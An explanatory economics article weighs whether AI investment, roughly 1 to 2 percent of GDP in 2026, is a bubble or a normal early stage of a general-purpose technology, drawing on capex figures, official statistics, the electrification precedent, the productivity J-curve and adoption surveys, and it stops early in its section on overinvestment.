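# AI investment as a share of GDP: a bubble, or a normal stage of a new technology?

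## What is spent on AI, and what would make it a bubble

Artificial intelligence (AI) investment is capital spending on the data centres, chips, networking equipment and power supply that companies need to train and run AI. In 2026 it is about $1 trillion worldwide, or close to 1 percent of world GDP. AI investment in the United States is nearer 2 percent of American GDP. Forecasters expect both shares to rise in 2027. Some economists see this spending as the ordinary cost of equipping an economy with a new technology. Others think that firms are building more than their customers will ever pay for, or that a useful technology and a financial crash can arrive together.

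Capital spending, or "capex", is money that a firm spends on assets it will use for more than a year, such as buildings, servers and electrical transformers. Wages, electricity bills and software subscriptions are running costs, which capex excludes. When an AI developer rents computing capacity, the rent is a running cost for the developer, but the owner's purchase of the servers is capital spending. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything that a country produces for final use in a year. The investment share is AI investment divided by GDP, but several widely quoted ratios divide worldwide spending by the GDP of the United States alone.

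The largest owners of cloud computing capacity are called hyperscalers, though lists of them vary. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) applies the word to the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which hold 65 percent of the world market. It calls Meta a "quasi-hyperscaler" because Meta's data centres mostly run its own applications. Most tallies of spending include five firms: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) adds SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory, and also counts OpenAI and Anthropic as hyperscalers, though they still rent most of their computing.

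A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. If AI is one, much of its benefit will go to firms that never build a data centre, and some of it will come late, after those firms have reorganised their work. That would make heavy early spending easier to defend, but it would also be harder to tell from early figures whether the companies building data centres will get their money back.

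### Two meanings of "bubble"

People who call AI a bubble may mean either a valuation bubble or overinvestment. In a valuation bubble, assets, usually shares, are priced above the value of their expected future profits, discounted for delay and risk. Overinvestment means that firms have built more capacity than will earn back its cost, regardless of their share prices.

A made-up example shows the difference between overinvestment and a valuation bubble. A company spends $100 billion on data centres whose expected profits are worth $80 billion today, so it has overinvested by $20 billion. If investors understand this and value the data centres at $80 billion, the shares are correctly priced and there is no valuation bubble. If the expected profits were instead worth $120 billion, the investment would be sound, but there would be a valuation bubble if buyers bid up the shares until the market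 valued the data centres at $200 billion. A later fall in the share price would not change what the data centres earn.

A valuation bubble and overinvestment can encourage each other. Expensive shares let a company raise money cheaply, and a large building programme gives investors a reason to expect growth. Still, they call for different evidence, because a valuation bubble depends on what investors could reasonably expect when they bought, while overinvestment depends on what the capacity eventually earns. A company and its shareholders may share a careful forecast that turns out wrong, leaving too much capacity and a lower share price even though nobody paid an unreasonable price. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) also separate the two dangers in *AI and the global economy*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. They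 warn that excessive optimism about AI could lead to overinvestment and weaker credit quality, and they treat a correction in asset prices as a further event with its own effects on lending and demand.

Neither definition mentions GDP. A country that invests 2 percent of its output in AI could earn high returns or lose most of the money. The investment share does show how much revenue the builders need and how much demand would disappear if they stopped building. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, write that the five largest American technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow along with their capital spending.

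### What the five largest builders spend

Company accounts are the natural place to start, because a handful of firms do most of the building and American securities law obliges them to report what they spend. Wachter and Wachter collected the figures for five of them, in billions of dollars:

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total | Total as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
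| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 | – |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 | 3.4% |

Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, then rose by 51 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 imply a further rise of 98 percent, and are based mainly on what the companies told investors. The 2027 forecasts are less certain because no firm had given formal guidance for that year in its regulatory filings when Wachter and Wachter published in June. The two economists inferred each number from signed contracts, lease commitments and revenue targets.

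The companies have since revised their plans for 2026. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) reports that at the end of October Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. With Oracle's $65 billion from the table, the total for the five is $785 billion to $805 billion. In the summer, stock analysts' consensus for the American hyperscalers was $794 billion, about 2.5 percent of US GDP. The pace late in the year is higher than the yearly total suggests, since Klein's six listed firms were spending at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter, about 3 percent of US GDP.

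The numerator and denominator of these ratios are mismatched in several ways. The numerator covers spending worldwide. Microsoft planned to spend roughly $80 billion in its 2025 financial year and promised only that more than half would go to the United States, and Carpinelli and colleagues report that about half of the world's data-centre capacity is there. The numerator also includes spending that has little to do with AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses and the ordinary cloud servers that host websites. These two faults make the share too high as a measure of American AI investment.

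The five-firm total is too low because it omits spending by other companies. Some of these, known as neoclouds, are smaller companies that own data centres and rent them out to AI developers and hyperscalers. Four neoclouds (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda), together with the AI developer xAI, spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025 by the Wachters' count. Hyperscalers' rental payments to neoclouds are not in the total either, because they are recorded as running costs. The five firms also follow different accounting rules. Microsoft's figure includes assets acquired through finance leases, Meta adds the principal it repays on such leases, and the other three report cash paid for property and equipment. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their figures do not match calendar years. Wachter and Wachter judge the accounting differences small compared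 with a fivefold rise in spending. That seems right for the trend, but the differences matter more when estimating whether the share is 1.8 or 2.5 percent of GDP.

### How Goldman Sachs gets to $1 trillion

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (August 2026) corrects the hyperscaler total for most of these faults. A team led by the economist Joseph Briggs made the estimate in steps.

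The team starts with the $794 billion and subtracts what the American hyperscalers spent in 2022, because the bank's equity analysts think nearly all the increase since then has gone to AI. It then adds companies that the usual tally misses. These include other listed American companies in the bank's baskets of AI-related shares, important private companies, and AI-exposed companies abroad. The team takes the private companies' spending from press reports and counts their whole capital budgets as AI. For foreign companies, and for American ones with less direct exposure, it counts only spending above the 2022 level.

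The economists also exclude financial leases where company accounts allow it, because when one company buys servers and leases them to another, both may report the same machines as capital spending. They then divide the total by location, using the announced locations of investment projects. These come mostly from the American hyperscalers, and the economists assume that most other firms spread their projects in a similar pattern. The exceptions are the large Chinese and Korean firms, whose AI investment they place entirely outside the United States.

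The resulting total for 2026 is $1 trillion worldwide, or 0.9 percent of world GDP, and $581 billion in the United States, or 1.8 percent of US GDP. The popular figure of $794 billion is therefore about $200 billion below the world total and about $200 billion above the US total. In a rough reconstruction, subtracting the Wachters' $155 billion for 2022 from $794 billion leaves about $640 billion, so firms outside the usual tally must account for roughly $360 billion of the world total, before any adjustment for leases.

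Goldman Sachs checked the estimate in two other ways. First, because spending on data centres is income for the companies that equip them, its economists compared the gross profits of listed companies exposed to the build-out, both realised and forecast, with what analysts had projected in 2022. Second, they estimated the rise in AI investment from government data for the United States and from trade data for the rest of the world, assuming that the American link between imports and AI investment holds elsewhere. Both methods gave around $1 trillion globally and just under $600 billion in the United States.

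That agreement is good evidence for the order of magnitude but weaker evidence for the choice of 2022 as a baseline, because all three methods measure a change since that year. Subtracting 2022 spending counts all later growth in the hyperscalers' spending as AI, including new warehouses, and leaves out what they were already spending on AI in 2022. The first error overstates AI spending and the second understates it, and outsiders cannot tell which is larger. Briggs concedes that some assumptions are hard to verify and that some double counting may remain where companies do not report leases separately.

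Other forecasts are similar. In May, CommBank's *AI investment surge set to lift global economic growth and reshape trade* (2026) added upstream industries to $740 billion of hyperscaler spending and estimated a total of nearly $1 trillion, or 1 percent of world GDP. The market researcher TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, though that figure covers their capital spending for all purposes. By November Goldman had raised its world forecast for 2026 to $1.1 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

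Gartner, a technology research firm, gives a much larger figure. It forecasts that the world will spend $4 trillion on AI in 2027, 47.5 percent more than in 2026, which puts 2026 at about $2.7 trillion. That is a little over 2 percent of world GDP, which Goldman's figures imply is roughly $115 trillion. But Gartner's total includes software and services as well as infrastructure. Infrastructure alone is $1.563 trillion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* (2026), and even that covers more than AI investment. *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Gartner counts devices and rented computing as infrastructure. A phone that a household buys is consumption. Rent for a server is a running cost, and adding it to the server's price counts the same machine twice.

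The figures for 2026 line up as follows:

| What the figure covers | Spending in 2026 | Divided by | Share | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capital spending by US hyperscalers, worldwide (analysts' consensus) | $794 billion | US GDP | about 2.5% | 3.4% in 2027 (Wachter and Wachter, five firms) |
| AI investment located in the US (Goldman Sachs, August) | $581 billion | US GDP | 1.8% | 2.5% in 2027, 2.8% in 2028 |
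| AI investment worldwide (Goldman Sachs, August) | $1 trillion | World GDP | 0.9% | 1.3% in 2027, 1.4% in 2028 |
| All AI spending, including software, services and devices (Gartner, November) | about $2.7 trillion | World GDP | a little over 2% | $4 trillion in 2027 |

### Why official statistics give lower and higher shares

National statisticians do not publish a category called AI, so economists who work from official data have to build one from other categories, and the result depends heavily on which ones they include.

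In *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin from January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees estimate American spending on data centres at 0.5 percent of GDP. The US Census Bureau's figures for data-centre construction cover the buildings but not the IT equipment inside. To include the equipment, they in effect multiplied those figures by four, following a McKinsey rule of thumb that the building makes up a quarter of a new data centre's cost and the equipment three quarters. Adding the construction of factories for chips and other computer hardware brought the total to about 1 percent of GDP by mid-2025.

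Their data-centre figure is lower than Goldman's 1.8 percent partly because it is older, and spending has roughly doubled since. It is also lower because the method leaves out power stations and captures little of what firms spend on putting new servers into existing buildings. The figure depends on the rule of thumb that equipment costs three times as much as the building. If equipment cost four times as much, the same construction sites would imply a share of a little over 0.6 percent.

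In the July bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues give newer figures of 0.8 percent of GDP for the United States and over 1 percent for Australia. Their text says these figures include hardware factories, but their chart labels them as data centres only. The chart is probably right, because the January figure with factories was already about 1 percent and the July text describes a steep rise. If so, American data-centre spending had by mid-2026 reached the bottom of the January bulletin's five-year projection of 0.8 to 1.3 percent.

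The January bulletin also gives a far higher figure, 5 percent of GDP, for all IT investment in the United States, including every firm's computers and software. That is more than at the height of the dot-com boom in 2000. Most of it is spending on things like office laptops and payroll programs, not AI. Carpinelli and colleagues note that software investment is about three times as large as investment in computer hardware, and Klein finds that software investment has kept growing at the same pace as before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. A rise in the 5 percent figure may well reflect AI, but its level mostly reflects how computerised the American economy already was.

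Klein's own measure falls between the extremes. He adds business spending on computers and telecoms equipment to spending on the construction of data-centre shells. The total was 2.5 percent of US GDP in the third quarter of 2026, against an average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024. The difference is 1.2 percent of GDP, or about $390 billion a year, well short of Goldman's $581 billion. The two figures cover different categories, and Goldman holds that official business-investment statistics undercount semiconductors. In April, Open Magazine's *Goldman Sachs Predicts Massive Chip Industry Growth Amid AI Explosion* reported that the bank's own estimate from the national accounts was $325 billion (1.1 percent of GDP) above the 2022 level.

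Whether AI investment has passed 1 or 2 percent of GDP therefore depends on the measure. Worldwide, it was just under 1 percent on Goldman's August estimate and about 1 percent on its November estimate. It is above 2 percent only on Gartner's measure, which includes software, services and devices. In the United States, it is above 1 percent on Goldman's and Klein's measures, but still below 1 percent on the latest BIS figure for data centres. It is above 2 percent if one divides the hyperscalers' worldwide spending by American GDP, or counts all business investment in computers rather than just the increase. On the only estimate that tries to separate AI from other spending and assign it to a country, the American share is 1.8 percent for 2026, and Goldman expects it to pass 2 percent in 2027.

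The forecasts have mostly moved upward. In November, Goldman projected worldwide spending of $1.8 trillion in 2027, which would be about 1.5 percent of world GDP, up from the 1.3 percent it expected in August. Goldman also forecasts US spending on a broader category, AI-related hardware and intellectual property. It expects this spending to reach an annual rate of more than $900 billion at the end of 2026 and $1.4 trillion, or nearly 4 percent of GDP, at the end of 2027, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). The central case in a Brookings Institution paper is $10.3 trillion for 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

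Some of this growth comes from higher equipment prices. Aldasoro and colleagues show in the July bulletin that American export prices for goods with high AI content rose markedly over two years, while prices for other goods fell or stayed roughly flat. They attribute this to AI firms increasing their investment much faster than semiconductor producers did. All the shares above use current prices, so they rise when memory chips become more expensive, even if nobody installs an extra server.

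### Imported chips and GDP growth

AI investment can be a large share of GDP without accounting for an equally large share of economic growth. Measured by spending, GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. Imports are subtracted because GDP covers only what the country itself produces. When an American company buys a foreign server, investment and imports both rise by the server's price, so GDP does not change.

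According to Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, a modern rack with 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to deploy, including its share of the land, building, power supply and cooling. The rack itself accounts for roughly two thirds of that. If the rack is imported, the project adds $4.5 million to investment and about $3 million to imports, so American GDP rises by about $1.5 million. The full $4.5 million still counts toward the investment share.

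AI hardware usually comes from abroad. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but companies in Taiwan and Korea do most of the manufacturing, and much of the final server assembly also happens abroad. American server imports in the first nine months of 2025 were almost double those of a year before, and came mainly from Mexico and Vietnam. CommBank's economists estimate that other economies will supply 58 percent of what the American hyperscalers spend on AI.

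This explains why economists gave such different accounts of American growth in 2025. Jason Furman of Harvard attributed 92 percent of the increase in demand in the first half of the year to information processing equipment and software. When Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted imports, the contribution of technology investment to first-quarter growth fell from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. After the same correction, it was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Technology investment supplied about 20 percent of GDP growth over the nine months, a large share for a category that makes up about 4 percent of GDP. But consumer spending contributed much more in the second and third quarters, 1.7 and 2.4 points.

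The correction may go somewhat too far. Statistical agencies may record some AI servers as materials that firms use up rather than as long-lived equipment, which would exclude those servers from investment. When an American chip designer earns profits on hardware that others make abroad, that income should be recorded as exports of services, but the accounts may not capture all of it. Carpinelli and colleagues raise both possibilities but do not estimate the size of either.

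AI investment's share of GDP also differs from its contribution to growth because growth depends on the change in spending. If AI investment stayed at 1.8 percent of GDP, it would add to growth only in proportion to that share. Goldman forecasts a rise from 1.8 to 2.5 percent in 2027, which means roughly $270 billion of extra spending in the United States, or a little over 0.8 percent of GDP. If 58 percent of that went to foreign suppliers, about 0.35 percentage points of growth would remain. This estimate is crude because CommBank's 58 percent refers to the hyperscalers' spending worldwide, but it falls between the two Goldman figures that Reuters reports for 2027, a direct boost to US GDP growth of 0.6 points with semiconductor investment included and 0.2 points without it.

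If the $581 billion of AI investment suddenly stopped, the direct loss to American GDP would be less than 1.8 percent, because imports would fall at the same time. Foreign exporters would bear much of the loss. Aldasoro and colleagues report that five firms accounted for 43 percent of Korea's export earnings in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27 percent two years earlier.

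## The case that this is a normal stage of adoption

Some economists consider it normal that heavy AI investment has produced little measured payoff. A general-purpose technology needs equipment first and then years of reorganisation by the firms that use it, so the costs come well before the benefits. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, writes that such technologies have paid off broadly only after years of spending on skills, management and institutions. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs also considers the amount of investment normal, because investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2 to 5 percent of GDP.

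### How suppliers and users depend on each other

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed three defining features of a general-purpose technology: it is widely used, it keeps improving, and it leads to further invention. In a comparison of electricity with computing, Jovanovic and Rousseau explain that the improvement keeps lowering costs for users.

Because users do much of the further inventing, their inventions and the suppliers' encourage each other. For example, a better chip may make it worthwhile for a hospital to develop a new way of reading scans, which adds to the demand for chips and makes the next chip worth designing. This feedback can be slow to start because the chip designer gets only part of what the hospital gains, and the hospital gets nothing for the value its example has to the designer. Each therefore invests less than would be best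 for the two together. On this theory, the usual danger is too little early investment, at least from society's point of view. A supplier's shareholders may see it differently, since they pay for the whole investment and receive only part of the benefit.

It is harder to say which technologies qualify as general-purpose. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, discuss a list that runs from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and they worry that history may not have been long enough for so many revolutions. AI is improving and has uses in most industries, but the two sides disagree, among other things, about whether it will prompt widespread invention among its users, so calling it a general-purpose technology today is a forecast.

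### Electric motors before and after factory redesign

The standard precedent is the electric motor, largely because of work by the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881, and about two years later electric motors were driving factory machinery. Yet in 1900 they supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

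In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the power from the shaft to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors kept the shafts and belts. In the "group drive" system, each motor turned a section of shafting that served several machines. This might save some fuel, but the machines still had to stand where the shafts were.

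The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy shafts or the strong walls that held them up. Owners could build on a single storey, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one department without shutting down the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that saving energy mattered less than getting more output from the same capital and labour.

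David and Wright give two reasons for the delay. Existing factories still worked, so it did not pay to scrap them, and electricity from the regional utilities became much cheaper only after 1914–17. Electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing then rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

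For those who think AI investment is normal, a company that gives its staff a chatbot but leaves its procedures alone resembles a factory that used an electric motor to turn the old shafts. The comparison is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence of a coming productivity surge than it seems. David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation of the surge in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, which pushed employers to keep and train better workers. The surge came from electrification and this change in the labor market together. The comparison also has a selection problem, because economists study electricity's long delay knowing that it ended well. A technology that disappointed everyone would have left a similar record for its first twenty years, but few people would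 have written about it.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) offers a more exact reason why benefits might be missing from the statistics. When a firm adopts a general-purpose technology, it must also retrain staff, rewrite procedures and reorganise departments. This work has lasting value, but accountants and statisticians mostly do not record it as investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are doing the work, and too high later, when the work begins to raise output.

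In a made-up example of the effect, a firm has 100 employees, who each produce $100,000 of goods a year, and its equipment never changes. For the first two years, ten employees redesign the work instead of producing goods, and in the third year five do. Each year of an employee's redesign work creates a hidden asset worth $100,000, which adds $20,000 a year to sales, starting the next year.

| Year | Employees redesigning | Sales | Hidden assets created | Measured productivity (before = 100) | Measured productivity if the redesign fails |
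|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | $10.0m | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | $9.0m | $1.0m | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | $9.2m | $1.0m | 92 | 90 |
| 3 | 5 | $9.9m | $0.5m | 99 | 95 |
| 4 | 0 | $10.5m | 0 | 105 | 100 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent, then ends 5 percent above where it began. If statisticians counted the hidden assets as output when the firm created them and as capital afterwards, measured total factor productivity would not change in any year. The firm gives up $1.9 million of sales over three years and does not make up the loss until year 7.

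For the whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a formula for the error. In words, the yearly understatement of productivity growth is

hidden investment per dollar of visible investment × visible investment as a share of output × (growth rate of investment − growth rate of capital).

The larger AI investment is as a share of GDP, the less hidden investment per dollar is needed to explain a given amount of missing output. In 2018 the three economists calculated that firms would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for every dollar of recorded AI investment to account for missing output worth 0.55 percent of American GDP. With AI investment at 1.8 percent of GDP, about 31 cents per dollar would now be enough. That is a modest assumption, especially since AI developers also often record the cost of training models as a running expense, as Estevao points out.

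The last term of the formula limits how long the explanation can hold. Official figures stop understating productivity once investment grows only as fast as the stock of capital, and they overstate it if investment grows more slowly. But this can take a long time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that counting hidden investment in research, software and computer hardware puts productivity for the whole economy 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The gap was still widening more than two decades after computers had become common in offices.

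Those estimates also depend on share prices. The method compares companies' market values with their recorded assets and treats much of the excess as hidden capital. Each dollar of recorded research and development capital went with $1.85 to $2.98 of market value, depending on what else the calculation included. If investors are paying too much for AI companies, the method will count the overpayment as hidden capital. The J-curve could explain weak productivity figures, but economists cannot use these estimates to rule out a valuation bubble.

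### How many firms and workers use AI

The electrical comparison and the J-curve both assume that firms are taking up AI and adapting to it. Estimates of how many firms use it range from 25 percent to nearly 90 percent, and the lowest estimate comes from the best sample. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses, drawn from a panel of 1.2 million. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

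The bureau then began to ask about use "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17.3 percent. It reached 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to the bureau's readings as reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Later that month an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The next two readings were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name seems to have had little effect on the answers.

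Other counts of firms using AI are higher. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with one by the consultancy McKinsey and with payment records from Ramp, a financial software company. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The main American source on workers is the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of people aged 18 to 64. Respondents who are in work answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and report how often they use it. Poleg charts the results up to the second quarter of 2026. Gallup and two partner organisations ask employees a similar question, and *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports the result.

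| Who answered | What counted as use | When | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses with employees (Census Bureau) | Any business function, last two weeks | To 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | Kent Applied |
| More than 85,000 US businesses in Ramp's records | Paying for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries | The firm currently uses AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
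| 1,719 McKinsey respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |
| US workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for work, past week | Second quarter of 2026 | Nearly 40% | Poleg |
| US employees (Gallup and partners) | At least weekly | Published October 2026 | 28% | Chalfant |

Much of the difference comes from firm size. The Census Bureau counts a business with three employees the same as one with 30,000, and most businesses are small. In McKinsey's survey, 36 percent of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the Census answers by employment, which raises the share using AI in the winter of 2025–26 from 18 to 32 percent. Ramp's figure comes from a non-random sample of companies, and the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?*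 (2026) notes that it misses free tools and AI features inside other software.

Workers in many occupations use AI, but usually for a small part of their work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and that 66 percent used it only to help with tasks that people still did. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). But less than 3 percent of individual job tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them. Executives told Yotzov and colleagues that they themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most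 report no change in how they work with colleagues. This pattern looks much more like the group drive stage of factory electrification than the unit drive stage.

It also weakens the form of the J-curve argument that assumes a large hidden investment, because that would require firms to spend heavily on reorganising, and most seem to have barely begun. If so, measured productivity is low mainly because AI has brought little benefit so far, and only partly because statisticians have missed it. *AI and the global economy*, the July bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues, describes many firms as still in a "wait-and-see" phase, experimenting while unsure about costs, regulation and reliability.

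The number of people using AI has grown quickly. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compared how fast technologies spread after their first mass-market products. They found that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer, and that its overall use had grown faster than that of personal computers or the internet. By August 2025, 54.6 percent of working-age Americans had used generative AI, according to Quality Digest.

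The comparison with electricity is less direct because the two adoption figures measure different things. Historians measure electricity by its share of all the mechanical power that factories used, which was less than 5 percent seventeen years after the first factory motors. The figure for AI is the share of American businesses that use it, which is a quarter four years after ChatGPT appeared. By the Census Bureau's definition, a factory with one electric motor among fifty steam-driven machines would count as a user. A closer equivalent might be the share of working time that involves AI. The executives' 1.5 hours is just under 4 percent of a 40-hour week, not far from electricity's share in 1900. The parallel is rough, since hours are a poor measure of software that can work unattended, and the executives answered about a year ago.

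### Telling a delay from a failure

A technology that never paid off would also show heavy spending and weak results in its early years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this rival explanation, that the promise of the new technology may be unfounded, and associate it with the economist Robert Gordon. In the made-up firm above, measured productivity in the first year is 90 whether the redesign succeeds or fails. The argument from delay is useful as evidence only if it predicts something that a failure would not produce.

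If this is a normal stage of adoption, firms that reorganised early should pull ahead of the rest. With electricity, David and Wright found that the industries which electrified more in the 1920s also gained more output from their capital, and that the link grew stronger during the decade. For AI, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms using it in more functions perform better commercially. This fits the prediction, but successful firms also have more money for experiments, so their success may have led them to use AI more. A better test would follow the same firms before and after they reorganised.

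If this is a normal stage of adoption, firms should also move from trying AI to changing how they work. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over six months. According to Tabarrok, 94.6 percent reported no change in the winter of 2023–24, and 95.7 percent did two years later. The share using AI rose from about 5 percent to 18 percent over the same period, partly because the question about AI use became broader. Extensive reorganisation would probably have led more businesses to report a rise or fall in employment. These results could come from either a successful technology in its early years or a disappointing one.

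If AI is a general-purpose technology, its benefits should eventually appear in ordinary industries. In the 1920s, productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. Estevao describes two possible futures for AI. In one, it spreads across industries. In the other, it stays largely with the hyperscalers and specialised providers, returns level off, and the economy is vulnerable once investment has peaked. In early May 2026, 39.7 percent of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14 percent in retail, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Over the next few years, the retail figure will be a more informative measure of AI's spread to ordinary industries than the average.

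The defenders' best reply is that business use of AI is still growing. Firms that tried AI and found it useless would stop using it and paying for it, yet the Census share has risen by more than 7 percentage points in a year, and the share of paying businesses in Ramp's records has grown. Firms have also carried out their plans to use AI. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9 percent of firms at the start of 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and actual use matched that by the end of June. In the first months of 2026, between 20 and 23 percent expected to use it within six months, and by early November 25 percent did.

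Executives also expect AI to raise productivity. Yotzov and colleagues found that 89 percent of the executives they surveyed had seen no effect on productivity over the previous three years. On average, however, the executives expected a gain of 1.4 percent over the next three, and those in America expected 2.25 percent. These forecasts are weaker evidence than the continued payments, because the executives may have approved the spending themselves. Rising use makes it unlikely that AI is worthless to business, but adoption figures cannot show whether it is worth spending about 2 percent of GDP a year on new equipment.

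The J-curve should eventually allow a clearer test. Goldman expects the American investment share to rise much more slowly in 2028 than in 2027. If hidden investment slows along with visible investment, measured productivity should start to catch up around the end of the decade. A slowdown in spending without that improvement would be evidence of failure, though not conclusive at first, because the firms that use AI may do most of their reorganising after the data centres are complete.

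### Chips may wear out before slow adopters arrive

Owners of AI chips have less time to earn a return than owners of early electrical equipment did. Motors, wiring and power stations could last for decades, while hyperscalers typically depreciate servers over about five or six years. A chip may lose its commercial value sooner if newer chips do the same work with much less electricity.

At the pace of the past year, half of American businesses would be using AI by early 2030, when chips installed in 2026 would be three or four years old. The chips' owners would still have some time to earn money from the new users. But this projection counts any business that uses AI at all, however little. Electricity took about nineteen years to go from less than 5 percent of factory power to just over half. Even if firms reorganised around AI twice as fast, owners would have to replace today's chips at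 least once before most of the benefit arrived. The land, buildings and power connections would remain useful, but they are the smaller part of the investment.

So the chips bought in 2026 have to earn back their cost mainly from customers who already use AI or will start soon. Goldman's indicators suggest such demand is strong for now. In August all of them, including the rental price of AI chips, were near the top of their range since 2022. High rents mean the existing chips are in use, but they are a poor guide to what the same chips will earn in 2029, after several more years of construction.

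## The case that firms are overinvesting

The short life of AI chips also worries economists who think firms are building too much. Most accept that AI is useful, and some expect it to raise productivity a great deal, but they doubt that the firms paying for the data centres will collect enough of the benefit, soon enough, to cover the cost.

### The gap between spending and revenue

In *Warning*, a New York Times opinion article, Bernstein and Cummings (2025) argued that AI was more likely than not in a bubble. Jared Bernstein had chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Ryan Cummings had worked there as an economist. They defined a bubble as investment in an asset that stays out of proportion to any profit the asset could plausibly generate, which is closer to overinvestment than to a valuation bubble. They pointed to OpenAI, which said it needed at least $1 trillion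 for data centres, while its expected revenue for the year was $13 billion. They conceded that the spending could pay off if large benefits arrived within five to ten years, but were sceptical.

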